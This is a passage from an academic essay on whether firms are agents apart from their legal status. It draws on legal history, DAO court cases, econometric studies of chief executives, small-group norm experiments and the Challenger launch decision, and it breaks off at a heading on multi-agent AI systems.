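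Philosophers have had a similar argument about registration. In *Tony Lawson's Theory of the Corporation*, Deakin (2017) compares the views of John Searle and Tony Lawson. Searle holds that registration creates a corporation by declaration, with no person or object needed to bear its rights, while Lawson holds that there must be a community, existing or prospective, for the law to treat as a person. Deakin observes that Lawson's claim would be hard to defend as a description of the rules, because people can validly register companies that correspond to no particular organisation. He suggests reading it instead as a claim about history, about the normal case, or about the purpose of having corporations. On any of these readings, Lawson can accept Searle's account of the act of registration.

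A more radical view is that firms do not exist apart from law. Deakin, Gindis and Geoffrey Hodgson define a firm partly by its legally recognised capacity to produce goods or services for sale, while Jean-Philippe Robé defines it as an organisation that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form. Because the first definition makes every firm depend on law, we cannot use it to determine how much of an organisation's behaviour would survive without law.

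### Why legal personality is weak evidence of agency

Legislators and courts grant legal personality because it is useful to someone, often for reasons unrelated to whether the recipient can form aims. In Blackstone's England, the law made every parish parson a corporation by himself so that the parsonage and its land would pass to the next parson and not to his heirs. Nobody supposed that this created a second agent. Hansmann and Kraakman count marriage in Wisconsin as a legal entity because the couple's joint creditors have an exclusive claim on the marital property.

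Legal boundaries also follow creditors' needs more closely than they follow decision-making. Hansmann and Kraakman describe a company that owns hotels and oil fields. It can run them as two divisions, or put each into a separate corporation under a parent whose board controls both. The decisions could be identical either way, but separate corporations can get better terms from creditors. A firm that supplies linen to the hotels can judge the hotel business but knows nothing about oil, so it will offer better terms if an oil disaster cannot affect its claim. If every legal person were an agent, the board would create new agents by incorporating the two businesses separately, even if they were run exactly as before.

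The law can also withhold legal personality from an organisation that makes decisions in the same way as one that has it. Scots law treats an ordinary partnership as a legal person, but English law does not. Two partnerships of architects, one in Edinburgh and one in Newcastle, might hold the same meetings and follow the same rules, but only the Edinburgh partnership would be a legal person.

The legal rules on what a corporation can do have also changed without any matching change in organisations. Blackstone taught that a corporation could not commit a crime. In the year he published this, the East India Company took over the taxation of Bengal. English courts now convict companies of crimes, surely because lawmakers wanted to deter and punish them, since the East India Company was at least as organised as many firms that face prosecution today.

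Petrin argues that lawyers should ask which rights and duties for firms would serve economic and social ends, rather than what a firm is by nature. That is sensible advice for a legislature, and Lord Hoffmann followed something like it in *Meridian*. But the more consistently legislatures and courts follow it, the less we can learn about agency from the rights and duties they assign. A court's findings of fact are better evidence. To decide whether a shareholder may sue on a company's behalf, a judge may have to find out how the board works and whether it can still decide independently of the people accused. Those findings would bear on whether the firm is an agent even if it had never registered as a company.

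## Case comparisons: firms without legal status and legal entities without firms

If the law makes firms into agents, an unregistered organisation should fail Pettit's two conditions for agency, a registered company should meet them, and a firm that loses its registration should stop meeting them. We can test this, at least roughly, because in many cases organisation exists without legal status or legal status without organisation. It also matters what each group used in place of the law it lacked, since an unincorporated business may still have a good deal of other support.

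### English companies without a charter

In 1720 Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which outlawed "presuming or pretending to act as a Corporate Body" without legal authority, and unauthorised issues of transferable shares, as the 1825 statute in *Repeal of the Bubble Act* recites. The merchant Humphry Morice was then planning a slave-trading company. *Mr Morice is said to appear at the head* reports that he asked five leading lawyers for a way round the Act, got several different suggestions, and soon let the project lapse. Lawyers took decades to find a legal form that got round the Act.

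The shareholders of an unincorporated company signed a deed of settlement, a contract that set out the directors' powers and the members' votes, and trustees held the company's property. A trustee legally owns the property but must use it for other people's benefit, and the courts protect it from the trustee's personal creditors.

Morley (2016), in *The Common Law Corporation*, argues that the trust gave businesses nearly everything incorporation did, including entity shielding and tradable shares, at lower cost. He finds that trustees held the property of docks, theatres, banks, insurers and at least one brewery, the Vale of Neath and South Wales. When Parliament first let businesses incorporate under a general statute in 1844, trusts outnumbered corporations by more than ten to one. Only four of the 882 large business trusts chose to incorporate.

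It is very hard to believe that incorporation made those four agents when they registered, while the other 878 ran railways and insured houses without being agents. An insurer had to adjust its premiums to its losses to last long, whatever its legal form.

Historians disagree about how well the trust substituted for incorporation. F. W. Maitland wrote in 1902 that by using trusts the English "made corporations without troubling king or parliament", but Armand DuBois called the trust-based company a "step-child of the law". Watson (2025) sides with the doubters in *The Foundations of Shareholder Capitalism*. These companies had trouble suing because they had no legal person to act as claimant, and courts treated their shareholders as partners liable for the company's debts. Morley concedes that the trust was never a perfect substitute. His figure of four in 882 is also weaker evidence than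 it looks, because an established company had already paid for its deed and adapted to working under it, so it had less to gain from incorporating than a new company did.

In Scotland, an unincorporated company was a legal person. Historians have usually thought that this made Scots law better for business, but *Different and better?* questions whether it gave Scottish companies a significant advantage, and describes the day-to-day difficulties that their status caused two banks and the Shotts Iron Company. So companies seem to have managed about equally well with or without legal personality.

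Sometimes the law was unclear. Hansard's *Joint Stock Companies* records a speaker in the House of Lords in February 1825 who declined to say whether unauthorised companies were legal but complained about the public's uncertainty. Such companies were taking deposits and paying claims all the while. If legal status makes a business an agent, it was uncertain whether these companies were agents, and a judge could have settled the question by ruling on a statute.

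These companies still depended on law. The state had refused them legal status, but its courts helped them by enforcing trusts. Firms could do less without the courts. Watson describes how Elizabethan partnerships used double-entry bookkeeping to keep the stock of the business apart from the partners' own money, and dates regular balance sheets to about 1608. Each partner could see from the books what he could claim from the firm, but outside creditors were not bound by the books.

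### A gang with a treasurer

An illegal business cannot ask a court to enforce its agreements. In "An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances" (2000), Steven Levitt and Sudhir Venkatesh analyzed four years of accounts from a Chicago gang. The gang's leader had kept the accounts to manage the business. He supervised an enforcer who handled security, a treasurer, and a runner who moved drugs and money. Foot soldiers sold the drugs on the street. The leader paid part of the takings to a central leadership that oversaw many local gangs.

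The accounts record spending on wages, weapons, hired fighters and payments to the families of dead members. The gang sometimes sold drugs at a loss while fighting a rival, apparently to keep its customers, which looks like the pursuit of a longer-term aim.

The gang relied on violence, threats, and the hope of promotion in place of law. Foot soldiers earned little for work that often got them killed, and Levitt and Venkatesh think that many stayed for the chance of a much better-paid position. A shop that holds a lease can call the police when a competitor moves into its premises, but the gang had no title to its street corners and had to fight for them. It also could not sue a supplier, borrow from a bank, or sell shares to raise money.

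The case shows that a business can have ranks, accounts and a strategy without any legal status. It is weaker evidence that the gang was a *group* agent, because the leader made the main decisions and kept the profits. His subordinates may have been closer to employees of a sole trader than to members of a board. The case for a group agent would be stronger if the gang kept to its methods under a new leader, but one set of accounts can hardly show that.

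### Organisations run partly by code

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members vote with digital tokens. Programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, carry out some of the group's decisions. A few DAOs have been involved in cases in American courts, usually over whom a plaintiff can sue.

*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that a limited liability company called bZeroX ran a platform on which people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The transfer was nearly an experiment, because the platform went on working in the same way. It still charged fees, which now went into a treasury, and token holders could vote to change the code, suspend trading or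 direct payments. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, alleged that the founders expected the change to put the platform beyond regulation.

The business therefore continued after the company gave it up. This counts against the view that legal status is what makes a group an agent, though the evidence has two weaknesses. The judge had to take the CFTC's allegations as true because nobody appeared for the defence. One of the founders also kept acting for the DAO, so the business may have continued more because of him and the code than because of any procedure the token holders followed.

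Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, Jason Civalleri, a lawyer in the industry, explained that anyone who appeared for the DAO would identify himself as a member and might become personally liable for what it had done. An ordinary company can send a lawyer without exposing its shareholders to that risk. Pettit thinks it important that a group agent can authorise someone to speak for it, and Ooki had no safe way of doing so. The judge called its absence a "strategic decision", but if every token holder stayed away out of fear, nobody need have decided anything on the group's behalf. The absence would then be an equilibrium of individual choices, which is how Jensen and Meckling see all corporate behaviour.

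The court held that Ooki was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the commodities statute. It imposed a penalty of $643,542 ($214,514 for each of three violations) and ordered the removal of the website. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also banned Ooki from trading and extended to outside firms that hosted the site or registered its domain name. A few months earlier, the law firm Proskauer reports, another federal court in California had let a private lawsuit involving the same DAO, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, proceed on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all the debts. The group thus received two different legal descriptions within a year, but it seems unlikely that it also changed from one kind of agent into another.

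Lido DAO, a much bigger business, pools customers' cryptocurrency, pledges it as security for checking transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and keeps 5 percent of the rewards. An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California (*Samuels v. Lido DAO*, 2024). A company called Dolphin argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was only software. Dolphin said the token holders' votes were mere polls and that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity.

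Judge Vince Chhabria found that last argument circular. According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired over 70 people, and he called these "the actions of an entity run by people". Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they mean to. He ruled that the investor had adequately alleged such a partnership, and that three large investment firms might belong to it. He dismissed the claim against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because nothing in the complaint suggested that it had helped run Lido.

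The ruling only allows the lawsuit to continue, and the judge left open who the partners are. Even so, his reasoning reverses the order in the view under test, because he looked first at what the organisation allegedly did and then gave it a legal status its founders had not asked for. But he was not applying Pettit's conditions, and even two people who run a market stall together are partners. The complaint also alleges that the founders and early investors hold most of the tokens. If so, and if they make the decisions among themselves, the group agent may be only those few people, like Strudler's three pirates.

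Code replaces some of what the law does for a company. A program can hold Lido's treasury and release money only after a vote, so a token holder's personal creditor cannot simply take a share of it. Like a locked safe, the program stops even people who never agreed to respect it. But a safe gives its owner physical control and no legal right, and a court can order whoever holds the key to open it. Code also does not limit liability. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* (2024) points out that someone who becomes a partner by buying tokens could face potentially unlimited liability for old debts. The blog's remedy is to form a proper legal entity.

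### Legal persons with nobody at work

Formation agents register companies in batches and keep them "on the shelf" until a customer wants one. As Watson points out, such a company is a full legal person. It has a name, a number and a director on paper, but it doesn't track or pursue anything. If a baker buys one, hires staff and opens three shops, an organisation grows around the existing legal person. The company then has a fairly good claim to be an agent, which it lacked before, though its legal status hasn't changed.

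A shell company does a little more. Suppose a man wants to own a London flat without being named as its owner. He has a company buy the flat and pays a professional director to sign whatever he sends. In law the company owns the flat, owes tax on it and can sue the tenant. But the director signs without deliberating, so the man makes the judgments behind the company's acts.

Some companies even run a large business in this condition. A bank that wants to sell its mortgages to investors may first transfer them to a company set up for the purpose, which collects the borrowers' payments and passes them on in an order that its contracts fix in advance. In "Special Purpose Vehicles and Securitization" (2005), the economists Gary Gorton and Nicholas Souleles called such companies "robot firms", because they have no employees and make no real decisions. Pettit's robot is more of an agent than they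 are, because it adjusts to each bottle, whereas a payment rule can only follow the cases its drafters thought of. (A company that an AI system ran would be harder to classify, since it might adapt to events without any staff.)

### Losing a place on the register

A firm can also lose its legal status by accident. If a British company stops filing its accounts, the registrar sends it warnings, publishes a notice and eventually strikes it off the register. The company then no longer exists in law, and whatever it owned passes to the Crown as ownerless property.

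Suppose a roofing company is struck off the register and dissolved after its director moves house and never sees the warning letters. Its ladders and the money in its bank account now belong to the Crown. The firm cannot sue a customer who refuses to pay, the director may be personally liable on any contract he signs, and the bank will freeze the account when it notices. But the crew still turns up on Monday, checks the weather forecast and postpones a slate job until Thursday.

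The director can usually have the company restored within six years, and the law will then treat it as having existed throughout. Something an official does years later can therefore determine whether there was a legal person on that Monday, but not whether the firm responded to the forecast.

The example is limited because in a firm this small, the agent may just be the director. A company with thousands of staff would probably notice the warnings, and if it missed them, it would soon find that it could not pay wages. We therefore rarely see how long a large firm could keep making decisions after losing its legal status, though it might well be only a few weeks.

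### One foundation on both sides of a border

The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which Ernst Abbe set up in Jena in 1889, owned a famous optical works. When American troops handed Jena over to the Soviet army in 1945, they took west dozens of the firm's managers and scientists, who started a new works at Oberkochen. Most of the workforce stayed in Jena. The Soviet authorities removed much of the machinery, and in 1948 the works became a state-owned enterprise. Each side claimed to be the real Zeiss. West German authorities accepted Heidenheim, near Oberkochen, as the foundation's new seat, while East German authorities maintained that it had never left Jena.

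The Jena side sued in London, in the foundation's name, to stop its rivals from using the Zeiss name. The defendants replied that nobody had validly authorised the lawsuit, because the council that claimed to act for the foundation got its powers from East Germany, whose government Britain did not recognise. In *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v Rayner & Keeler Ltd (No 2)* (1966), the House of Lords let the lawsuit go ahead. It reasoned that Britain recognised the Soviet Union's authority over the territory, so English courts could treat East Germany as a subordinate body that the Soviet Union had set up. In 1970, however, an American appeals court upheld a ruling that the US trademarks belonged to the western foundation. The two sides divided the name by agreement in 1971 and combined after German reunification.

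Whether the Jena council could speak for Zeiss depended partly on British foreign policy. Both works made microscopes and camera lenses before, during and after the lawsuits, and no judgment changed how either made decisions. The judgments did affect who could use the name and trademarks, which have value only if outsiders must respect them.

The case is better evidence about a firm's identity than about whether a firm needs legal status, because each works had some legal form throughout. On Micheler and Chim's account, a lasting structure is what makes a firm. After 1945 that structure survived in two places, and there may be no right answer as to which one was the old firm. A legal answer was still needed, because somebody had to own the trademarks.

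### No incorporation is not the same as no scaffold

These cases are not a random sample. Morley works from court reports, which cover only companies that lasted long enough to have a dispute. We know about the Chicago gang because its leader kept books and somebody shared them, and Ooki and Lido had enough money to be worth suing. Groups that fell apart because they lacked a legal form left few records, so we cannot learn from these cases how often firms without legal status fail, or how large they can get before failing.

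These cases can still refute the universal claim that no organisation can be an agent without incorporation. One clear exception would be enough, and the English insurers and banks seem to provide many. But they don't refute the broader claim that no organisation can be an agent without some outside support. The English companies had courts that enforced trusts. The gang had guns, but it also did business in a city where other people obeyed the law, so its customers had dollars to spend and its suppliers had roads to drive on. Exchanges list Lido's tokens, and its employees presumably expect a court to help them if they don't get paid.

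A firm with no scaffold may be impossible to find. Without shared customs, people would have no common way of deciding anything, so there would be no organisation. Customs that the members maintain among themselves are probably better seen as part of the firm, as by-laws are. It is unclear how much of the remaining support has to come from outsiders. The state is a useful test case because it makes its own law.

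List and Pettit count states among group agents. A state's decision structure is set out in its constitution, which is law, but no higher authority enforces it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how this can work. He argued that every legal system rests on a rule for recognising what counts as law, and that this rule exists only because judges and other officials accept it and act on it. In Britain an Act of Parliament is law because officials treat such Acts as law. Officials keep the legal order going by doing this, and they are themselves appointed, paid and directed under it.

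A state may need another state's law to get started. Canada's constitution began as a British statute of 1867, and until 1982 Canada had to ask the British Parliament to amend important parts of it. By then Canada had long been fighting wars, signing treaties and running its own economy. When Britain gave up the power, Canadian officials carried on much as before. In Bourrat's terms, Canada had endogenized its scaffold, and it had clearly been an agent for many years before it finished doing so.

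Even a state depends on other states for some of its powers. Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991 and has since held elections, collected taxes and issued its own currency, but for more than thirty years no member of the United Nations recognised it. It could govern the people who lived there but could not join the International Monetary Fund or borrow from the World Bank, because both require other states' acceptance.

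## Field studies and experiments: does a firm's conduct survive a change of people?

When bZeroX handed its trading platform to Ooki DAO, the legal status of the business changed but its operations continued. Researchers can also study cases where the organisation stays the same but its people change. If the firm still behaves as before, the personalities of its current members can't fully explain its conduct.

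Suppose a brewery has refused to borrow for thirty years. If the only reason is the founder's dislike of debt, the policy should end soon after she sells the company. If it continues under three later chief executives who all borrowed freely elsewhere, the cause is probably something already in place at the brewery, such as budgeting rules that leave no room for interest payments. Defenders of group agency need some firms' conduct to persist in this way when the people change.

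The test can mislead in both directions. If the brewery hires only people who already dislike debt, or if banks refuse to lend to any brewery in the region, it would then keep avoiding debt for reasons unrelated to its organisation. And if a new chief executive persuades the board to borrow, this doesn't show that the brewery had no view of its own, since people also change their minds on a friend's advice.

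### How a practice outlasts the people who follow it

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the standard account of this persistence in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They used the word "routines" for a firm's regular patterns of behaviour, from running a machine to deciding how much to spend on advertising. In their view, a firm remembers its routines mainly by performing them.

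When a firm receives an order for ten barrels, a sales clerk sends a slip to the warehouse, the warehouseman loads the barrels and sends a note to the accounts office, and a bookkeeper sends the bill. Nobody needs to know the whole procedure. If the warehouseman leaves, the clerk still sends slips and the bookkeeper still complains when no note arrives, so between them they teach his successor the job, even if nobody ever wrote it down. Nelson and Winter also thought of a routine as a truce. The driver and the warehouseman may once have argued about who should do the loading, but neither wants to start the argument again, and a newcomer takes over the arrangement they settled on.

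All of this consists of personal habits, as an individualist can point out, but each person's habit depends on what the others do. The routine should therefore survive if the staff leave one at a time and probably collapse if they all leave on the same day.

### What founders leave behind

Semiconductor firms are a good test of whether strategies persist, because their technology changed so fast that an old strategy could easily become a bad one. Warren Boeker studied 53 of these firms in "Strategic Change: The Effects of Founding and History" (1989). He found that the circumstances of a firm's founding "imprint" its initial strategy, partly by creating agreement inside the firm about how to compete. The imprint was not permanent, since later conditions also affected how far a firm kept to that strategy.

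Holbrook and colleagues (2000), in *The nature, sources, and consequences of firm differences*, compared four early entrants to the semiconductor industry: Sprague Electric, Motorola, Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories and Fairchild Semiconductor. The firms differed in their technical goals and in how well they connected research with manufacturing. The paper traces these differences to the firms' origins and argues that they lasted because the firms found it hard to change.

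Two of these firms had some of the same people. Eight of Shockley's staff left in 1957 and founded Fairchild, which became an industry leader, while Shockley's laboratory never succeeded commercially. The same engineers achieved much more at Fairchild, which could be evidence that the organisation made the difference. But an individualist could reasonably attribute the difference to their getting away from William Shockley, a notoriously difficult manager.

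Eisenhardt and Schoonhoven (1990), in *Organizational growth*, studied American semiconductor firms founded between 1978 and 1985, with sales data for 92 of them. The founding team affected growth more than later chief executives did, and its effect increased over the years. This counts against the idea that a firm's current chief executive alone determines its character, but it is still evidence that particular people matter. Founders who still work at a firm can influence it directly, and growth measures a firm's performance more than its conduct.

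### Do managers take a style with them?

If managers bring their own ways of running a business, a manager's second firm should come to resemble the first. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, looked for this among large American companies from 1969 to 1999. They followed slightly more than 500 top managers, each of whom had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms, and about 600 firms in all. Their model was

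y = year effect + firm effect + controls + manager effects + error,

where y is some policy of a firm in a given year, such as its debt. The firm effect captures whatever is constant about the firm, and the controls cover changing circumstances such as its size and cash flow. Bertrand and Schoar then asked how much better the model fitted the data once it included the managers. They measured this by adjusted R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for, with a penalty for adding variables.

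| Policy or result | Adjusted R² without managers | With managers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Number of acquisitions | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Debt | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Return on assets | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Some of the differences between managers were large. A manager at the 75th percentile was associated with a return on assets about 3 percentage points higher than the model otherwise predicted, and one at the 25th percentile with a return about 3 points lower. The average return on assets in the sample was 16 percent.

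Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether a manager's style carried over to the next firm. When a manager's first firm had one point more debt than the model predicted, the second firm tended to have 0.4 points more. For dividends the figure was 0.8. To test whether the second firm was already moving that way and had hired someone to match, they repeated the analysis as if each manager had arrived three years early. The figures fell to 0.02 and 0.06, which suggests that the change came with the manager. For capital spending, the figure using actual arrival dates was only 0.05, so that style hardly carried over, even though adding managers had improved the model's fit.

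The table does not show that the firm matters more than its managers, even though most of the model's fit is there before managers are added. The model without managers also includes the year and the firm's changing finances. And if a manager never leaves a firm during the period, the model cannot separate her effect from the firm's, so the "firm effect" includes whatever such managers contribute.

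The more serious difficulty is that boards do not hire at random. A board that wants to buy other companies will look for someone who has done it before. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge this and therefore make no causal claim. To address the problem, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the firm's plans, such as death, illness and, in some tests, ordinary retirement. In a 2011 summary of their working paper, *Managers Who Lack Style*, they report on 8,615 American firms between 1990 and 2007. They found no significant abnormal change in asset growth, investment, debt or profitability after such departures.

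The published version, *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce 2013), compared these departures with ones that boards may have brought about or planned. Policies did change abnormally after the latter, and they changed more when the firm probably had a wider choice of successors. So a new chief executive seems to make a difference when the board wants change. But Fee and colleagues also concluded that managers do not carry their styles from one employer to another, and that the usual statistical tests are unsuitable for detecting style.

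Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) demonstrated the statistical problem in *Revisiting managerial "style"*. They tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's results and generally got weaker ones. They then assigned managers at random to firms where they had never worked, and these made-up careers "explained" the firms' policies about as well as the real ones. A likely reason is that a firm's debt changes slowly from year to year, so any block of five consecutive years will look distinctive regardless of which manager is assigned to it.

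This undermines the table above, but less clearly undermines the comparison between a manager's first and second firms, where the result did depend on when the manager arrived. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (*The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, 2020) also followed managers between firms and found that managers help to explain how exposed a firm is to market-wide risks. Many of the same doubts apply to their approach.

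Averages may also hide differences between kinds of business. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos present a theoretical model in which managers in complex environments attend to what they already know best, so small differences in expertise can produce very different firms. In simpler environments, how managers divide their attention reduces these differences. If the model is right, an unplanned change of boss might hardly affect a cement company but transform a film studio.

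The finding about planned departures can support group agency. If the brewery's board decides that the brewery must expand and hires a chief executive known for expanding firms, the expansion follows from the board's judgment, and the brewery carries it out through the new chief executive, as Pettit's second condition requires. An individualist will point out that directors are people too, and a study of chief executives can't settle whether the board's plan would survive a change of directors.

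### When the chief executive is in hospital

A firm that permanently loses its chief executive appoints another, but when the chief executive falls ill, the firm usually has to manage without one for a while. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched the hospital records of chief executives with the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. They compared the same firm under the same chief executive in different years, so how boards choose chief executives should largely not affect the results.

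A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay lowered operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, from roughly 8.6 to 8.1 percent of assets. Investment and growth also declined, and the risk of financial distress rose. The effect was about half as large for other senior managers. Bennedsen and colleagues found the same effect for illnesses that medical research does not connect with stress, which suggests that failing businesses were not making their chief executives ill. The result also held in firms that did not replace the chief executive afterwards.

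Chief executives die too rarely for us to learn much about ordinary firms from their deaths. In *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), an earlier draft with a smaller sample, chief executives died in 0.2 percent of firm-years and were hospitalized in 6.5 percent. Hospital stays of fewer than five days had no significant effect in that sample.

These results, from a large sample and a careful method, support the view that individuals matter. They may be compatible with the findings of Fee and colleagues, who tested whether it matters *which* person is chief executive, while Bennedsen and colleagues tested whether it matters that somebody is doing the job. A firm may need someone in charge even if its conduct depends very little on which qualified person that is. The firms also differ. INSEAD, where Bennedsen teaches, describes the Danish ones as small and medium-sized, while Fee and colleagues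 used a database of mostly listed American companies.

The loss is also fairly small given how long these people were away. Bennedsen and colleagues report that employees who spend four to six days in hospital miss an average of 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay. A ten-day stay therefore probably means well over a month's absence, during which the firm kept most of its profitability. Some of that continuity comes from the firm's customers and machines rather than its way of making decisions.

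The effect was large in family firms and in firms without a board, as one would expect if a decision structure can partly replace a person. When one man decides everything in a firm, he may well be the agent rather than the firm, as with the roofing company that was removed from the register.

### Passing on a judgment that nobody can check

Real firms rarely replace everyone while their circumstances stay the same, but experimenters can do this with small groups. Many have used a visual illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People asked how far it moved usually say a few inches. Since there is no right answer, they are easily influenced by what others say.

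Jacobs and Campbell (1961) placed confederates in such groups and had them report movements of 15 or 16 inches. People not exposed to confederates reported about four. The members were then replaced one at a time. The newcomers' estimates started high but soon fell sharply towards the ordinary figure. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), thought that the confederates' figure had been too odd to last. Their own confederates gave a wider range of answers, centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. The confederates had all left after three rounds, and ordinary subjects kept replacing one another for eight more. These norms lasted better than Jacobs and Campbell's, and the 12-inch norm lasted better than the 18-inch one.

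Neither experiment told the subjects that they belonged to an organisation. Lynne Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, varied exactly that. She used the same illusion, with a confederate who started the group off with unusually high estimates, and gave the subjects one of three descriptions:

- They would be judging the light together with another person.
- They were members of a model organisation, in which people come and go as they do in a large company.
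- They were members of the organisation, and one of them held the position of "Light Operator".

The light, the room and the task were the same each time. Zucker measured how faithfully subjects passed the estimates on to newcomers, whether they kept to those estimates later, and whether they resisted someone who gave much lower ones. On all three measures, the high estimates lasted better when she mentioned an organisation, and best when there was also a title. When she mentioned only another person, the estimates drifted back towards the usual figure as members changed.

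So a few words can make a practice more durable, even without a contract, pay or threat. Zucker (1987) later explained that people treat institutional patterns as facts or rules outside themselves, and that these patterns belong to formal structures rather than to particular individuals. A subject who replaces the Light Operator takes over a position, and may feel that a way of judging comes with it.

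The light in Zucker's experiment never moved, so there was no movement to perceive, and Zucker recorded only what subjects said. Micheler and Chim therefore go too far when they say, in support of their theory of the firm, that the experiment shows an organisational context changing how people perceive physical facts. Some subjects may have guessed that a member of an "organisation" was supposed to agree with its senior members, and they had nothing to lose by agreeing.

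People are less likely to keep a practice that is a nuisance to follow. MacNeil and Sherif describe an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971) in which three people who could not talk to each other had to choose numbers that added up to a target. The experimenters assigned each group a procedure and replaced one member at a time, for 11 generations. Groups with a difficult procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy procedure kept it throughout, although others would have worked just as well. An arbitrary practice can therefore outlast everyone who first followed it, but apparently not if every newcomer has a reason to drop it.

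A firm's stated values can also have little effect when daily practice contradicts them. Micheler and Chim cite research by Ehrenhard and Fiorito (2018) on 25 large European banks that had adopted values such as integrity and fairness but were involved in scandals. Ehrenhard and Fiorito attributed much of the misconduct to systemic problems that several parts of a bank, often including the board, knew about.

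Zucker's groups preserved a false belief about a light but did not act on it. The belief's persistence, like that of an old ceremony, is therefore weak evidence that the groups were agents.

### Changing course when results fall short

Better evidence of agency comes from firms that change what they do when they miss a target. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March proposed that a firm judges its results against a level it regards as satisfactory. Above that level it mostly carries on, and below it the firm starts looking for something to change. The satisfactory level partly depends on how other firms are doing and partly on the firm's own past, which one can write as

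new target = a × old target + (1 − a) × latest result,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. A high value means that the firm is slow to revise its expectations.

Henrich Greve studied format changes at American radio stations in "Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change" (1998). A station that switches format, say from country music to talk, risks losing its existing listeners. Greve found that stations became less likely to switch as their audience share rose relative to their targets. This effect was weaker below the target than above it, so stations far below target switched less often than a straight-line rule would predict.

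A market price responds to present supply and demand, but on Greve's account a station also responds to its own past. Two stations might each have 5 percent of the audience, one after years at 4 percent and the other after years at 7. They would respond differently, because each compares its present share with its own record. Something in the station has to keep that record and use it in the decision. This comes fairly close to List and Pettit's combination of an aim and a picture of the circumstances.

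Greve (2003) found a similar pattern among Japanese shipbuilders. Those whose returns fell below target spent more on research and development. But Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) found that after the American airline and trucking industries were deregulated, the companies that had been most successful before were the most likely to keep their old strategies, and their performance suffered for it.

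The formula also allows a firm to close the gap without improving, by lowering its target. Suppose a station with a target of 6 percent drops to 4 percent and stays there. If a is one half, its target falls to 5 percent the next year, then to 4.5, then to 4.25, so the gap nearly disappears within a few years. Pettit's robot never comes to accept a fallen bottle, however many times it fails. But people often lower their targets after failing, so this is hardly a reason to deny that radio stations are agents.

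An individualist can explain these results more simply. Station managers want to keep their jobs, and a falling audience threatens them, so they try something new. If that fails, the owner dismisses the manager, and the next one brings a new plan. Greve's results fit this explanation as well as they fit one that treats the station itself as an agent. To separate the two, one would need to know whether a station kept the same target and responded to it in the same way after its managers changed, which Greve was not testing. The studies of chief executives examine changes of people, and the studies of targets examine adjustment, but the case for a group agent needs evidence of both in the same firm.

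### The Challenger launch

The best-known study of an organisation that went wrong concerns NASA, a government agency, and its contractor Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning because they feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. NASA managers questioned the engineers' data. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

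In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA managers had followed the safety rules, though she had first suspected them of breaking the rules to keep to the schedule. Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, found that the seal still had a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. When the damage happened again, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and each safe return made the next decision easier. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". By 1986 the rules required numerical evidence to stop a launch, but the engineers had mostly incomplete data and a strong professional worry.

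An individualist can fairly point to the choices made that evening. Thiokol wanted to keep its NASA contract. One of its senior managers, Jerald Mason, told the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund gave way. Had Lund refused, the launch would probably not have gone ahead. These choices are a good reason not to treat "the culture" as an excuse, but they don't explain why the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when one might expect NASA to have had to prove that it was safe. That burden came from five years of decisions, most of them made without any such pressure from Mason.

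The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 offers a rough test of whether conduct survives turnover. Foam damaged the shuttle's wing at launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. Most of the important posts had changed hands since *Challenger*, yet the board that investigated the *Columbia* accident concluded that practices from the earlier period had returned. NASA was still short of money and under pressure to meet its schedule, so similar circumstances may explain the similar conduct as much as anything one generation of managers taught the next.

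Even if Vaughan is right that the organisation produced the error, that alone would not make NASA an agent, as the hospital's empty afternoons showed. It matters more that NASA had procedures for detecting faults and often postponed launches when they found one. With the O-rings, the same procedures gradually led NASA to treat a warning as a reason for confidence. If the procedures usually worked, NASA was an agent that made a terrible mistake, much as the robot is still an agent when a photograph of a bottle fools it.

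## Studies of multi-agent AI systems: what the developer's design contributes

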